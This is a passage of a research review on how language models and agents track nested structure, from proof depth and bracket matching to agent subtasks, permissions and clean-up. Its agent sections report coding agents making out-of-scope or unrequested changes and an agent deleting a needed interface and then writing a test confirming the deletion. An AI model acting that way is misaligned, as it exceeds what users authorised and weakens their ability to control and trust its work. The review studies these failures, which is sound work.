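A proof can be very deep, meaning that its tree of steps is tall, without opening any assumptions. Suppose we want to derive "if p then r" from "if p then q" and "if q then r". With conditional proof, one assumes p, derives q and then r, and closes the assumption. Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, used an older style of proof, named after the mathematician David Hilbert, that has no temporary assumptions, so every line stays usable to the end. It needs seven steps for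 the same result because it builds the conclusion from general axioms. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 9,000 such proofs, and it was 98% accurate at depth seven.

PROLONG, a benchmark from October 2026, also measures this kind of depth. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) generated 2,400 questions about programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each program is a set of rules and facts, and the model must decide whether a statement can be proved from them. A typical rule is `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)`, which means that `p(X,Y)` is true if `q(Y,X)` and `s(X)` are both true. The depth is the largest number of rules between the statement and the facts, and it ranges from 0 to 22. Each program comes with one provable and one unprovable statement, so random guessing gives 50%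 accuracy.

All eight models were nearly perfect at shallow depths, but most were close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, staying accurate up to depth 16 before falling to 67% at depth 20. Answering a third of the questions correctly and choosing at random on the rest would give the same score. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5 up to depth 12 and was near chance at depth 22.

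The programs also get longer with depth, from a median of 133 tokens to about 62,000. To separate the two effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested four open-weight models on questions of different depths about the same programs, which had a median length of 2,604 tokens. Depth made the task harder, with average accuracy falling from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. Length did too, since accuracy at depth 0 was 99% in the original test, where the depth-0 programs were short.

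PROLONG does not test nested assumptions, because its problems involve no temporary assumptions. A model can solve them without a stack by starting from the facts and adding each new conclusion to a growing list. A model that works backward from the question has to track the conditions it still has to prove, and a stack would be a natural way to do that.

The mistakes look more like failures to find a proof than failures to track which assumptions are in scope. As depth grew, several models answered more often that statements were unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave this answer for 97 of 100 provable statements, claiming that support was missing when it was in the program. Models often gave wrong reasons even for correct answers. GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 statements unprovable at this depth, but for only 34 of them did it name the fact that was actually missing in its reasoning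 summary.

Training can help models follow longer chains of inference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used reinforcement learning to train models on logic problems of increasing depth and measured how many training steps they needed to reach 90% accuracy. With only "if–then" rules, the number of steps grew as depth to the power 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. When the problems also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all", the exponent rose to 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as much training. Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long chains are not inherent to transformers. They controlled the depth of the proof and the logical operators, but not how many assumptions were open at once, so the result may not apply to nested assumptions.

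### Negation, where only odd or even matters

Counting is the right method for nested negation. In standard logic two negations cancel, so "not not p" means p and "not not not p" means "not p". The negations are all identical, so their order doesn't matter. To evaluate a row of them, a machine only needs to track whether their number is odd or even, which takes one bit. Computer scientists call this task parity.

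The simple count works only if each negation applies to everything after it. In "not (p and not q)", one negation applies to p and two apply to q, so the total of two is wrong for p. The answer for each letter depends on how many negations are open around it. If a formula also uses brackets for plain grouping, a closing bracket may or may not end a negation, so the machine again needs a record of what each open bracket started.

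In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) pointed out the link between nested negation and parity, and proved that a transformer cannot compute parity at every input length if each attention head reads exactly one token. The proof fixes a small share of the input, say a tenth of the bits, to values that attract the attention heads. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the input is, so in a long enough input at least one of them has no effect. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the output is wrong in one of the two cases.

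Real transformers can average over many tokens, which gets around this proof but leaves a practical difficulty. With 1,000 bits, one more 1 raises the average by only 0.001, yet it must reverse the answer. As the number of 1s goes from 0 to 1,000, the right answer reverses 1,000 times, whereas Dyck-1 has a single threshold, at depth zero.

Later work showed that parity is harder for transformers to learn than to represent. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that computes parity perfectly. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that transformers whose answers depend on many individual tokens sit at isolated points in the space of possible weights. Such solutions are hard to find through training because small changes to the weights ruin them. Training instead favours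 functions whose answers seldom change when one token does, which is the idea behind the sensitivity theory that Altabaa and colleagues included in their comparison. A method that needs almost no memory can therefore be hard to learn, so memory size is a poor guide to what a transformer will learn easily.

The errors with negation in ProofGrid have a different cause. The formulas contain only two or three negations in a row, few enough to count easily, but the models misapplied the rules for them. DeepSeek Reasoner did not allow a proof to cancel a double negation, on the grounds that the formula had three negations. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that a formula with three negations also has two that can be cancelled. GPT-5.2 treated "not B" and "not not B" as not complementary, although the prompt defined two formulas as complementary if either is the negation of the other. It applied the same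 definition correctly in other proofs.

### Nested clauses with misleading verbs

A model can also avoid tracking structure by relying on the familiar meanings of words. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested this in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* with CenterBench, a set of 9,720 questions about English sentences with one to six nested clauses. In "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", the verbs match the nouns in reverse order, as closing brackets match opening ones. A count of open clauses shows how many verbs are still to come, but not which noun each verb matches.

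Half of the sentences are plausible. In the others, the researchers paired each noun with actions typical of another, so that a waiter delivers mail and a mailman seats a waiter. The nesting is the same, but a model that matches verbs to their usual subjects will get these sentences wrong.

With reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80% of questions correctly at one level of nesting and between 24% and 52% at six. Whether a sentence was plausible made little difference at one or two levels. From three levels on, the models did better on plausible sentences, and at six levels the average gap was more than nine percentage points. On questions about the consequences of an action, however, they did worse on plausible sentences.

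The growing gap suggests that these models relied more on meaning as the structure got harder to follow. But the published implausible examples also have more two-word verbs, such as "neighed at" and "pedaled past", than the plausible ones. Several of these verbs in a row make it harder to see where one ends and the next begins.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

A model has now helped to produce a proof far longer than any in these tests. Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, according to Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann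 Hypothesis*, November 2026).

In Lean, an assumption has a name that exists only inside its own subproof, and the checker rejects any step that uses it elsewhere. A proof that passes the checker has no scope errors, even if the model that wrote it can't keep track of scopes without help. So although the Riemann proof is strong evidence of what a model can prove with a checker, it is weak evidence of how well the model keeps track of open assumptions on its own. The rejected drafts would be more informative, because they would show how often the model tried to use an assumption after its subproof had ended.

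## Subtasks, permissions and clean-up in agent plans

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or clicking on web pages, and reads the results before it acts again. Its plans can nest like programs and proofs, with a task opening subtasks that may open subtasks of their own. Each subtask has its own goal, may need permissions that should end with it, and may leave something to clean up. When a subtask ends, the agent has to return to its parent, the task that opened it. A computer system rarely reports an error if the agent leaves a temporary change in place, whereas a proof checker rejects any step that uses a closed assumption.

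Agents often fail at parts of this, but the link between these failures and the bracket experiments is inferred. The evidence for counting comes mostly from small models that predict one token at a time. The studies of agents below measure behaviour over many actions, and none of them changes an internal count to see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Two changes left to undo

Suppose an agent has to repair a table in a company's database. It first pauses the alerts that would call out staff during the work. It then takes temporary write access to the data for an inner step.

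| Step | Action | Still to undo, latest last | Number | May the agent write? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause alerts | alerts | 1 | no |
| 2 | Take write access | alerts, write access | 2 | yes |
| 3 | Repair the table | alerts, write access | 2 | yes |
| 4 | Give up write access | alerts | 1 | no |
| 5 | Test the repair | alerts | 1 | no |
| 6 | Resume alerts | nothing | 0 | no |

After step 3, a counter would hold 2. This would show that two changes remain to be undone, but not which two or in what order. If the agent resumed the alerts first, the count would fall to 1, just as in step 4, but the agent could still write to the database and its tests might alert staff.

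The agent also can't tell from the number of open changes alone whether a permission still applies. Suppose the agent temporarily turns on detailed logging during step 5. Two changes are open again, as they were during the repair, but the write access has ended. The repair and the logging are sibling scopes, like the functions with different values of `x`.

A stack would hold both changes in order. A lookup could find them in the record of the agent's earlier actions, if that record is still in the model's context (the text it can read). Unlike a bracket model, an agent can also check the monitoring system to see whether the alerts are on.

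Even the right name and the right order may not be enough to undo a change. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the changed state. If the staff had silenced one noisy alert before the agent arrived, turning on every alert would not restore the original settings. An agent that gives up write access before finding a mistake in its repair cannot reverse the repair by itself. Some records must be made before the change. In an example from *CoAgent* (2026), deleting a database destroys the information needed to rebuild it.

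### Failures with a correct plan

An agent can fail at a nested task without losing track of the nesting. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) separates planning from execution in 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest shop of a chain and saving it as the home store. A model writes a list of subgoals and then turns each one into clicks and typing. After each attempt, a model checks whether the agent has reached the subgoal, and the agent moves on, tries again or revises the plan.

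To test execution alone, Aghzal and colleagues gave the models plans based on experts' annotations. GPT-5-nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. The plans were flat lists of about three subgoals, so there was hardly any nesting to track. A 73% chance of completing each subgoal would be enough to produce GPT-5-nano's 38.5%.

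Many of the errors came from poor grounding, meaning the agent did not connect a step of the plan to the right thing on the page. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing, and 32% of its direct jumps to a web address led to pages that did not exist. When the model had to write out both an action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a list of valid actions. In 10.4% of failures, the agent repeated the same action more than three times, which could also reflect poor memory.

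One round of replanning improved the results, although the new plans matched the experts' plans less closely. Among plans in ordinary English, the share of expert steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. The agents apparently needed to see a website before they could write a plan that worked on it, so the problem was that they didn't know the site, not that they forgot open subtasks.

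All three models were small and cheap, and GPT-5-nano judged the results, including its own. Stronger agents may make fewer grounding errors, in which case other causes would account for a larger share of their failures.

### Plans declared and plans carried out

Agents usually write their own plans but may not follow them. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested three open-weight models on four benchmarks in September 2026. In one condition, the model wrote a plan and then worked with ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. The plan stayed in the context, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every step in the declared order, ignoring any extra actions in between.

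Between 12% and 68% of runs kept to the plan, depending on the model and benchmark. The table lists the percentages for Qwen3.6-35B by number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
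| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |

The score requires every step to match, so it would fall as plans grow even if the model's memory did not get worse. On Mind2Web, a constant 77% chance of keeping each step would give scores of 31% for plans of four or five steps, 18% for six or seven, 10% for eight to ten and 4% for twelve. The measured scores are almost exactly these, so this benchmark gives no evidence that a step is harder to keep in a longer plan. SWE-bench Verified shows a similar pattern. On ALFWorld and WebArena, scores fall faster than a constant rate would predict, though tasks with longer plans may also be harder.

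Hierarchical plans, which divide subgoals into further steps, are the kind most like nested brackets. On three of the benchmarks, agents typically followed fewer than 25% of them. But these plans are also longer. When Oota and colleagues had the models write every kind of plan for the same ALFWorld tasks, hierarchical plans averaged 10 to 13 steps and step-by-step plans about four.

Leaving a plan is sometimes right, since an agent should drop a step that turns out to be unnecessary. It is also hard to judge, and two people who rated 100 of the ALFWorld runs had an agreement score of only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, so the percentages are rough.

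In another condition, software around the model enforced the plan. For hierarchical plans, it kept the tree of subtasks and handed them out to separate workers. On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 48% to 84%. The enforced hierarchical plans did better than unenforced plans in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. (Oota and colleagues also report 92% on ALFWorld, but for a method that carries out several plans and keeps the best result.)

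We would expect these gains if a model loses track of its place in a plan that is only part of its context. But they could also arise because the workers have smaller problems to solve and probably less text to read. Success also doesn't depend on finishing the plan. DeepSeek completed the whole hierarchical plan in only 37% of the ALFWorld tasks but solved 84% of them.

### Putting the parent task back into context

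*ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) deals directly with the return from a subtask to its parent. The model writes a full list of subtasks and starts on the first. If that subtask is too large for a single action, the model writes another list for it. When a subtask ends, the software puts the parent's latest reasoning and remaining subtasks back into the context, and the model revises the list before it continues.

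ReCAP normally keeps only the opening instructions and the last 64 exchanges in the context, so the original plan can drop out during a long task. ReCAP prevents this by putting the parent task's plan back into the context. In effect, the software keeps a stack of unfinished plans, from the main task down to the current subtask.

Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task. They used GPT-4o for everything except SWE-bench Verified, where they used GPT-4.1. ADaPT is an earlier method that also divides tasks into subtasks but handles them in more isolated contexts. The table gives success rates in percent.

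| Benchmark | Steps | ReCAP | ReAct | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 1–10 | 63.5 | 63.5 | – |
| ALFWorld | 4–25 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 (older model) |
| Robotouille, immediate actions | 10–57 | 70.0 | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| Robotouille, delayed actions | 21–82 | 53.0 | 24.0 | 14.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5–257 | 44.8 | 39.6 | – |

ReCAP's largest gains were in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen where an agent prepares dishes from recipes. In the version with delayed actions, the agent can do other work while something cooks. On the three longest recipes with immediate actions, ReCAP succeeded in 60%, 50% and 20% of runs, while ReAct succeeded in none. On the short FEVER tasks, the two methods scored the same.

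Either a memory problem or trouble recovering from obstacles would produce this pattern. In one example, lettuce was on the cutting board that the agent needed for an onion. The ReAct agent kept putting the onion on top of the lettuce and taking it off again, while the ReCAP agent moved the lettuce to a table. The ReAct agent kept track of its next step but did not identify the obstacle, so restoring the parent's plan may have helped by making the model reconsider.

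Unlike ReAct, ReCAP also repeated the rules of the environment every ten calls to the model. It cost about three times as much as ReAct on ALFWorld ($118.40 compared with $37.89 for the whole test set). The two SWE-bench results also come from different agent software.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested it on a single recipe, a cheeseburger with lettuce and tomato. The full version succeeded in 80% of runs. When the software returned only the names of the subtasks, without the parent's reasoning, success fell to 55%. Success fell to 10% with a limit of three levels and to zero with a limit of two, because the model could not break the work down far enough.

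None of these variants stopped returning the parent's plan altogether, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that central idea. The recipe was also a poor choice because the two methods had performed similarly on it in the main comparison, where ReCAP succeeded in seven of ten runs and ReAct in six of ten. The parent's plan also contains the goal, the remaining steps and their order, so returning it would help both an agent that had only a count of open tasks and one that had forgotten the task. One could separate these cases by returning only the number of open tasks in some runs and only the parent's name in others.

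### Resuming an interrupted task

An interruption is a simple form of nesting, since the agent has to deal with something else and then return to its task. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested this with five voice agents that were reporting results to a user and were instructed to continue after an interruption. On average, they did so 74% of the time after a pause, but only 49% after the user had asked a question. Gemini resumed after 90% of pauses, but its rate of leaving out required information was still 43%.

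An agent answering a question has just one unfinished report to remember. Dai and Fan's models could typically count dozens of letters, so a counter is unlikely to have run out of range here. *Joi-Bench-Task* suggests that the question gave the agents a second goal, which they had to pursue while remembering the first.

In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a properly nested test for agents that navigate simulated homes. Task B interrupts task A, and task C interrupts B. The agent must complete C, then return to B and finally to A, the order a stack would give. But at each return the software repeats the instruction for the task to be resumed, so the agent never has to remember which task that is.

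This makes the test a useful comparison, because any failures must have another cause. The table shows how often, in percent, the researchers' own agent reached its first target after each return on the three parts of the benchmark.

| Source of the navigation tasks | Return from C to B | Return from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| SG3D | 1.9 | 24.5 |
| HM3D-OVON | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| GOAT-Bench | 56.0 | 64.0 |

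The agent often failed even when it was given the order of tasks. After an interruption, it has to find its next target from a new position, which is hard in itself. Returning to the outer task was also no harder than returning to the inner one, except on HM3D-OVON, where it was harder by one percentage point.

### Undoing temporary changes

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents do what users expect but do not say, using 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. Some requests were for temporary changes, which an agent should reverse later. In 64% of the analysed cases of this kind, the agents made no plan to reverse the change.

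The figure probably overstates how often agents forget. The users never asked the agent to reverse the change, so an agent could fail because it didn't infer that it should. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. A test of memory would have to tell the agent to restore the setting later and give it other work in the meantime.

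Agents also make mistakes when clean-up is the whole task. *RepoClean* (2026) asked seven models to remove obsolete code from software projects. In one case, Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm it was gone. The agent knew it had to remove something but misjudged what. However, the obsolete code was not the agent's own temporary work, so the agent had no earlier actions to remember.

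If an agent stops partway through a change, it has to work out how much of the change took effect. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined recorded runs where this happened and found that about one in four attempts to continue left the task's requirements violated. A count of open subtasks would not help, because it doesn't show how much of an interrupted subtask took effect.

### Permissions that should end

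Several studies have measured whether coding agents do more than the user authorized. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested agents on 128 requests each. Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When each request came with a statement of what it allowed, none of the agents proposed an action outside it.

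These agents had mostly failed because nobody had told them the limits, not because they had lost track of the limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that stating the limits makes the test easier, because the agent can check its actions against the text instead of inferring what the user would accept. In that study, removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

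In both studies, the permissions applied to the whole task. The write access in the example should end before the task does, so a statement at the start of the prompt would not be enough. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) is closer to the example because its main agent grants separate permissions for each subtask. In one case, an untrained model gave an image-analysis subtask access to a whole folder, while a trained one gave it access to only the three files the subtask needed. This comparison covers how much access the agent grants but doesn't test whether it withdraws that access on time.

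*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) has a category for actions that outlast their purpose, such as scheduling follow-up work after a one-time request. But an agent might do this because it thinks the extra work is helpful, even if it knows the original task has ended.

No one appears to have tested the most relevant combination, cleaning up after a permission has expired. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a change. None of them measured whether an agent could undo its effects on other systems once its authority had lapsed.

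### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

The strongest evidence against a general inability to manage nested plans is the length of the tasks that agents now complete. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November, up from about one hour in March 2025. Software work of this length almost certainly involves subtasks within subtasks, so models must have some way of returning to unfinished work, with or without written notes.

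The exact number is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

This growth also makes it less likely that counting is what limits long plans. In Dai and Fan's tests, models with longer horizons tended to count further, but counting capacity has improved far more slowly than horizons have. Counting identical letters may, however, use a different mechanism from tracking open subtasks.

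A long time horizon does not show that an agent cleans up after itself. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. An agent can also pass a task with a checkable answer by getting the answer right, even if it leaves a permission open. A 50% success rate, though impressive on tasks this long, is too low for unsupervised work on a live database.

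### Telling counting apart from other causes

If the agent in the example left the alerts off, at least four different problems could be responsible.

| Cause | What happens in the example | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting without order | The agent knows how many changes are open but not which | It reports the right number but names or undoes the wrong change |
| Lost context | The record of pausing the alerts is out of view or gets too little attention | Errors increase with the amount of text since the pause, even if no new subtask opens |
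| Wrong goal | The agent never intended to resume the alerts | Its plan has no such step, and an instruction to resume them fixes the problem |
| Poor grounding | The agent tries to resume the alerts but uses the wrong command | It names the right change, and a simpler command fixes the problem |

The studies of agents support the last three causes more than they support counting errors. Aghzal and colleagues observed many grounding errors even when the plans were correct, and coding agents stopped taking out-of-scope actions when the limits were stated. Goals can also go out of date. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that web agents often kept acting on old assumptions after a user had changed the request. ReCAP's gains on long tasks are consistent with either lost context or counting errors as the cause of failure.

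An experiment could vary the order of the two changes to test whether the agent only counts them. In half of the runs, the agent would pause the alerts and then take write access, and in the other half it would do the reverse. The experimenter would stop the agent while both changes were open and ask which one it should undo first. The correct answer depends on the order, but the count is 2 in every run, so an agent that kept only a count would have to guess. An agent that had lost the record completely should also get the number of open changes wrong.

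A second question could test permissions. After write access ends, the agent would open another subtask at the same depth, such as the detailed logging, and the experimenter would ask whether it may still change the database. An agent that linked permissions to depth alone would say yes. For an open-weight model, researchers could then replace the activations from a moment when one change was open with those from a moment when two were open, much as Dai and Fan did with rows of letters. If the agent began to act as though it had write access, with no change to the text in its context, that would be direct evidence that it uses depth to decide what it may do.

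## Keeping the nested state in writing or in a tool

If the agent in the alerts example kept a written list of the changes it still has to undo, it would not need to track them internally. A model can likewise track open brackets by writing the stack into its reasoning trace. Software outside the model can also hold the nested state, or check the result.

### A stack in the text

For the string `([]{})`, a model that writes the stack after each token produces the last column of this table.

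| Line | Token | Action | Stack, top at right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | push | `(` |
| 2 | `[` | push | `( [` |
| 3 | `]` | pop `[` | `(` |
| 4 | `{` | push | `( {` |
| 5 | `}` | pop `{` | `(` |
| 6 | `)` | pop `(` | empty |

A transformer that answers in one pass must compute the answer from the string in a fixed number of layers. One that writes the trace runs through all its layers again for every token, and each line is a small task. To write line 5, the model needs only the stack on line 4 and the next bracket. It doesn't need to know the depth, because the top of the stack is always the last item on the line. It still has to keep its place in the string and copy the rest of the stack correctly.

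Full traces get long. For n openers followed by n closers, the written stacks contain n² items in total, or 10,000 for 100 pairs. Writing only the pushes and pops takes one entry per bracket, but then the top of the stack is no longer at the end of the latest line. After line 5, the model would have to look back past two closed pairs to find the `(`, which is the original problem. Writing the depth beside each entry would let the model look up the latest push at the current depth.

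### What written steps add in theory

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without intermediate tokens place them inside TC⁰, the class of threshold circuits that Altabaa and colleagues included among their seven theories. With unlimited intermediate tokens, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of general computation, which reads and writes one cell at a time on an unlimited tape.

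*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing only on the order of t tokens. Each token records the machine's new control state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read a cell, the transformer looks up the most recent token that recorded a write to it. This is the bracket lookup with tape position in place of depth. The position is a running count of moves, and the transformer writes it out at regular intervals so that it only has to add up the moves since the last time.

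Checking brackets is already within TC⁰, so the extra power matters more for nested tasks that combine values. For example, computer scientists believe that evaluating nested logical formulas is outside TC⁰.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) applied the idealized learner of Huang and colleagues to written traces. They proved that if the traces use a fixed set of symbols, the guarantee of length generalization covers no problem outside TC⁰.

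The two obstacles they identify also affect the two ways of writing a stack. Rewriting the whole stack requires copying arbitrary strings, and keeping a list of changes requires finding the latest of several entries for the same cell. Neither operation extends reliably to longer strings.

Their solution gives each cell its own marker and records every change as an old value and a new one, so the model can find the current value by counting. Suppose the log for level 2 of a stack contains "empty to `[`", "`[` to empty" and "empty to `{`". It has one change to `[` and one away from it, but one change to `{` and none away, so level 2 holds `{`. The C-RASP program for bounded-depth Dyck uses similar counts for each level and type, but here the number of markers grows with the problem, so the depth has no fixed limit.

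With markers and recorded changes, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) had already shown a similar result by adding relative position encoding to C-RASP.

Kraus and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences of up to 30 tokens and tested them on up to 60. For parity, traces that recorded changes worked at twice the training length, while ordinary traces failed. Markers also helped with nested logical formulas, but the researchers had placed them in the order in which a correct evaluation works through the formula, which revealed part of the nesting. The reported results come from the three best training runs for each format, so they show what training can achieve but not how well a typical run does.

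### Reasoning models on long bracket strings

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested how well five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models could judge whether strings with three bracket types were correctly nested. These smaller models write reasoning traces and were trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They could write up to 75,000 tokens per answer, and were tested on 100 strings at each of 12 lengths from 2 to 500.

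Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length towards a floor. The decay scale is the number of extra brackets it takes for the gap between accuracy and the floor to shrink to about 37% of its previous size. Laber and colleagues estimated it twice, once with the same floor for all models and once with a separate floor for each. The table gives the results at the recommended setting for output randomness.

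| Parameters | Decay scale, shared floor | Decay scale, separate floors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32 | 27 |
| 7 billion | 62 | 42 |
| 14 billion | 390 | 39 |
| 32 billion | 302 | 45 |
| 70 billion | 362 | 34 |

On long strings, the larger models' accuracy falls to about 50%, which is what guessing gives, while the smaller models' accuracy falls to near zero because they often give no answer. Fitting a separate floor for each model predicts held-out results much better than fitting a shared one, and it leaves almost no trend with size, although at two other randomness settings the largest model lasts just under three times as long as the smallest. With a shared floor, the largest model seems to last about 11 times as long. Much of the apparent advantage of size on long strings therefore comes from larger models finishing their answers.

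A decay scale of 34 is short. At that scale, a model whose accuracy started at 100% and had a floor of 50% would be right on 61% of strings with 50 brackets and 53% of those with 100.

The test does not require a stack. Laber and colleagues made the incorrect strings by deleting one bracket from a correct one, so a counter for each bracket type or a check for odd length would catch every error. They argue that the models did not use the length, because nearly all answers from the larger models contain the word "stack". This is decent evidence that the models attempted to use a stack, but not that they did so correctly.

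Doubling the length of a string made correct answers only about 1.5 times as long, which is also puzzling, because a trace with one line per bracket would double in length. But some of the correct answers on long strings must be guesses, and those may leave out steps.

Stronger models also have trouble. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 the stack algorithm in the prompt and did not allow them to run code. The task used 30 bracket types, and after each bracket the models had to output the closing bracket for the top of the stack. Accuracy fell rapidly as the strings got longer. GPT-5 also failed the Dyck tasks of Altabaa and colleagues with reasoning on, though the answer format may have caused the failure.

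In the published example, one bracket stays open while a long series of short pairs opens and closes after it. The stack rarely holds more than two items, so depth was probably not the problem. The models used so many tokens on reasoning that Takashiro and colleagues could test them reliably only on strings of up to about a thousand brackets.

A published excerpt from Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning shows one way a written stack can fail. The model wrote "[previous stack state]" and then "[updated stack]" where the stack's contents should be. These lines follow the algorithm's format but store nothing the next step could use. But Anthropic's interface may return a condensed version of a model's reasoning, so the full text might have contained the stack.

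### One wrong line

Even in a properly written stack, an error on one line carries over to the lines after it. If the model wrote "empty" on line 3 of the trace for `([]{})`, it would then write `{` on line 4 and "empty" on line 5, each correct given the line before. On line 6, the `)` would have nothing to match, and the model would reject a correct string. An error lower in the stack can stay hidden until that item reaches the top. The original string is still in the context, so a model could recover by starting again, but only if it notices that something is wrong.

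Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, measured errors on single steps and on whole programs. They ran about 300,000 Python functions, recorded what happened at each step and trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict these records. The table shows results, in percent, on single steps of programs from the CruxEval benchmark for the trained models and for the original model, which got only a prompt.

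| Model and size of step | What runs next | Variables | Stack | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, one line | 53.8 | 26.9 | – | 10.6 |
| Trained, one line | 99.5 | 97.7 | – | 96.3 |
| Prompted, one instruction | 74.1 | 80.4 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Trained, one instruction | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Python translates each line into these instructions, which are smaller operations that keep intermediate values on a stack. Training raised accuracy on this stack from 5.8% to 98.8%, so the original model's low score was due more to a lack of practice with such records than to a limit of the architecture. The stack does not hold the chain of open function calls, so the result does not show that the model can track deeply nested calls.

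Accuracy on whole programs was lower. The model that worked line by line predicted the right output for 73.3% of programs, using 8.3 steps on average. If errors were independent, 96.3% accuracy per step over 8.3 steps would give 73%, close to the measured figure. The same calculation for the instruction-level model gives 63%, but that model scored 73.5%, so its errors must have been concentrated in fewer programs. Writing the steps still helped, since a model trained to give the output directly scored only 49.3%.

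In both of these methods, the model sees the program and the current state, but not the earlier steps. Keeping the full history worked slightly better on the short CruxEval programs, at 78.7%, but replacing the old state with the new one worked better on long runs. On a simulated binary counter, the line-by-line model solved eight of nine inputs, including one that took 14,055 correct predictions in a row, while a model that kept the history solved four. The counter has only four bits, so this shows that a model can update a small state reliably for a long time, but doesn't show that it can handle deep nesting.

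A state that replaces the history has to contain everything needed later. The variables alone were not enough, because in a loop over `a`, `b`, `a`, they have the same values at the first `a` and the last, so they don't show how far the loop has got. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues therefore added a record of each loop's progress.

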